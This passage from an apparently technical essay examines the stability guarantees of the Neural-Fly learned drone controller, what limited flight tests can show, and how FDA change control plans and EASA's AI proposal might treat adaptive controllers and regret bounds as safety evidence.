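Here d is the part of the force that the network can't represent with any choice of weights, ε is measurement noise, a is the best set of weights for the current wind, and ȧ is how fast those weights change. The setting λ pulls the estimated weights towards zero, which keeps them from drifting but adds an error in strong winds. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants that depend on the drone and the controller.

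This is a stability result, not a regret bound, and it applies to each flight separately, so a good flight in one wind can't offset a bad one in another. However, to calculate the limit before a flight, an operator would need to know the largest model error d in winds the drone has not yet flown in, and the training data don't reveal it. In a strong wind the drone also tilts further than it did in training, so the network, as well as the weights, has to extrapolate. If the wind changes instantaneously, ȧ is infinite and the formula gives no limit.

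The paper describes its method as one that "effectively guarantees stable and fast adaptation to any wind condition". This is true only if the motors can deliver the force the controller commands. The drone's maximum thrust is 2.2 times its weight, so while holding its height it can push sideways with at most √(2.2² − 1), or about 2, times its weight. No controller could hold it in place against a stronger sideways force. O'Connell and colleagues leave flight near these limits to future research. The proof also assumes that the commanded force acts immediately, but they measured delays of 15 to 30 milliseconds from computation and communication alone.

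### What the known physics supplies

In Neural-Fly, a conventional controller flies the drone using its known mass and the laws of motion, and the network only helps predict the remaining force. A general neural policy, which maps sensor readings directly to motor commands, lacks several advantages of this design.

The drone can measure the remaining force at every step, whatever it is doing, so it doesn't have to try a dangerous manoeuvre to find out how the wind is acting on it. A robot that learns only from the outcomes of its actions may have to. Adaptation is also simpler because, with the network fixed, fitting 12 weights to measured forces is a convex problem, unlike retraining the whole network.

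The conventional controller also limits the damage from a bad prediction. O'Connell and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded even if the network always outputs zero, although the bound then has to allow for the full force of the wind. A general policy has no such controller, so a bad output goes straight to the motors.

A robot walking on oil would benefit less from this approach. Shi and colleagues assume that the motors can cancel the unknown force, but a foot on a slippery floor can push sideways only as hard as friction allows, even if the robot predicts the slip perfectly.

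### What a few flights can establish

In each wind, six laps took about 38 seconds, so each controller flew for about three minutes over the five winds. Three minutes is enough to compare tracking errors and show that extrapolation to 12.1 m/s is possible, but not to estimate the rate of rare crashes. At 95% confidence, three minutes without a crash rule out only rates above about one per minute. To show that a drone crashes less than once in 1,000 flight hours, an operator would need about 3,000 hours without a crash, in winds that represent actual use. A smooth, uniform wind in a tunnel doesn't represent gusts around a building. O'Connell and colleagues also flew outdoors, with a mean error of 7.5 cm, but the wind reached only about 4.9 m/s.

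Papers from 2025 and 2026 test drone controllers further outside their training conditions, but they add little confirmed evidence from real flight. *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports successful tracking in winds of up to 10 m/s, five times the training maximum. This is a much larger relative extrapolation than Neural-Fly's, though the wind was weaker. *MetaTune* (2026) moved a policy into a more realistic simulator without further training. The policy tracked more consistently than a fixed controller under strong disturbances, but the fixed controller was sometimes slightly better at low speed and in weak disturbances.

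*Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) uses a good design for measuring the effect of distance from training. The policy was trained in simulated mean winds of 3 to 12 m/s and then tested in winds of 13 to 15 m/s. The main tests pair each flight with one by a standard controller in identical wind and sensor noise, which removes much of the chance variation. One measure, the share of flights in which the learned controller tracks better, is too coarse for safety because it counts a crash the same as tracking worse by a millimetre.

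*Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) states that its method does not handle disturbance parameters outside the training distribution and has no formal stability guarantee. It also lists bursting as a risk, a known problem in adaptive control in which errors suddenly grow, though this did not happen in the experiments.

### Planned changes to medical devices

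A significant change to approved medical software normally needs a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 2022 law, however, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application and, once the FDA authorizes the plan, make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers both manual updates and "continuous learning", in which the software updates its model automatically.

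A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It also sets acceptance criteria for the tests in advance. The test data should be independent of the training data, generally come from several other sites, and represent the device's intended patients and settings. By this standard, a robot that practised in ten buildings would need tests in other buildings, not just on other floors of the same ten.

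The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) points out that some changes still require a new application. According to the 2024 text, these are likely to include significant changes that the plan doesn't describe and planned changes that don't follow its methods. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorized plan may face legal action.

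The four questions for regret bounds show how much these kinds of evidence differ:

| Question | Bound of Shi and colleagues | Theorem of O'Connell and colleagues | FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the comparator? | A controller with the true force | The planned path | Acceptance criteria set in advance |
| What is averaged? | Steps and environments | Nothing | Whatever the criteria average |
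| Which distance is used? | None, but all environments must fit one formula | The largest model error during the flight | None, but tests must represent the intended use |
| What must be known beforehand? | The formula, and limits on its parameters and the disturbance | Limits on model error, noise and changes in the wind | The planned changes, their risks and how to test them |

An FDA plan still has the problem of averages, because the result depends on how the manufacturer writes the criteria. Suppose a drone maker promised a mean tracking error below 6 cm. Neural-Fly would pass if the error were averaged over the five wind conditions in the tunnel, since that average is 5.5 cm. If the limit applied to each condition separately, Neural-Fly would fail in the varying wind and at 12.1 m/s, where its error is 8.7 cm.

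The FDA also has a rule to keep devices from getting gradually worse. Some manufacturers get approval by showing that a new device is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan. Otherwise, each device could be slightly worse than the last and still count as equivalent.

### Changes too fast to test

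A plan of this kind suits occasional updates, which the manufacturer can test before release. Neural-Fly changes its weights 180,000 times an hour, too often for anyone to run an acceptance test on each change. The manufacturer of a medical device that adapts this way would probably have to present the adaptation rule as a fixed part of the device, limit how far the weights can move, and test complete adaptations under many conditions.

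It is also unclear what counts as a change to the model. A transformer that adapts through its growing record of experience never changes its weights, so a reviewer might see its adaptation as normal operation but treat Neural-Fly's as continuous learning. Both raise the same safety questions because the device's behaviour depends on data it collected after approval.

### The European proposal for aviation

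The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they apply to systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with people (Level 2). The framework includes supervised and unsupervised learning. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply it to the rules of each area of aviation. EASA's concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers the same two levels.

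Neural-Fly fits this framework only in part. Its network learned from measured forces, a form of supervised learning. But its controller corrects for the wind 50 times a second, and it doesn't advise a pilot or share a task with one in any obvious sense. The rules on learning during flight matter most for such a system. If EASA required the weights to stay fixed after approval, Neural-Fly would lose the adaptation that its stability proof depends on.

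### Using a regret bound in a safety case

A regret bound could serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The FDA does not include a regret bound in the three parts of a change plan, but it accepts alternative approaches that meet the legal requirements, so a manufacturer could submit a bound as supporting evidence.

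A manufacturer would find it hard to use the bound of Shi and colleagues to show that a drone's average tracking error is below 10 cm. Suppose γ/(1 − ρ) is 10, the wind displaces the drone by at most 5 cm per step before correction, and other disturbances add at most 0.5 cm. Even if the shared part of the force is already known, the bound falls below 10 cm only after about 176,000 steps in the same wind, or about an hour at 50 steps per second, and it then limits only the average error over that hour. The manufacturer would also have to justify the values of γ, ρ and W, probably with flight tests that measure the tracking error directly.

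Published guidance cannot show whether any manufacturer or AI developer has already relied on a regret bound in a certification file or safety case. The FDA's public summaries of approved devices may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so a bound could contribute to an approval without appearing in the public record.
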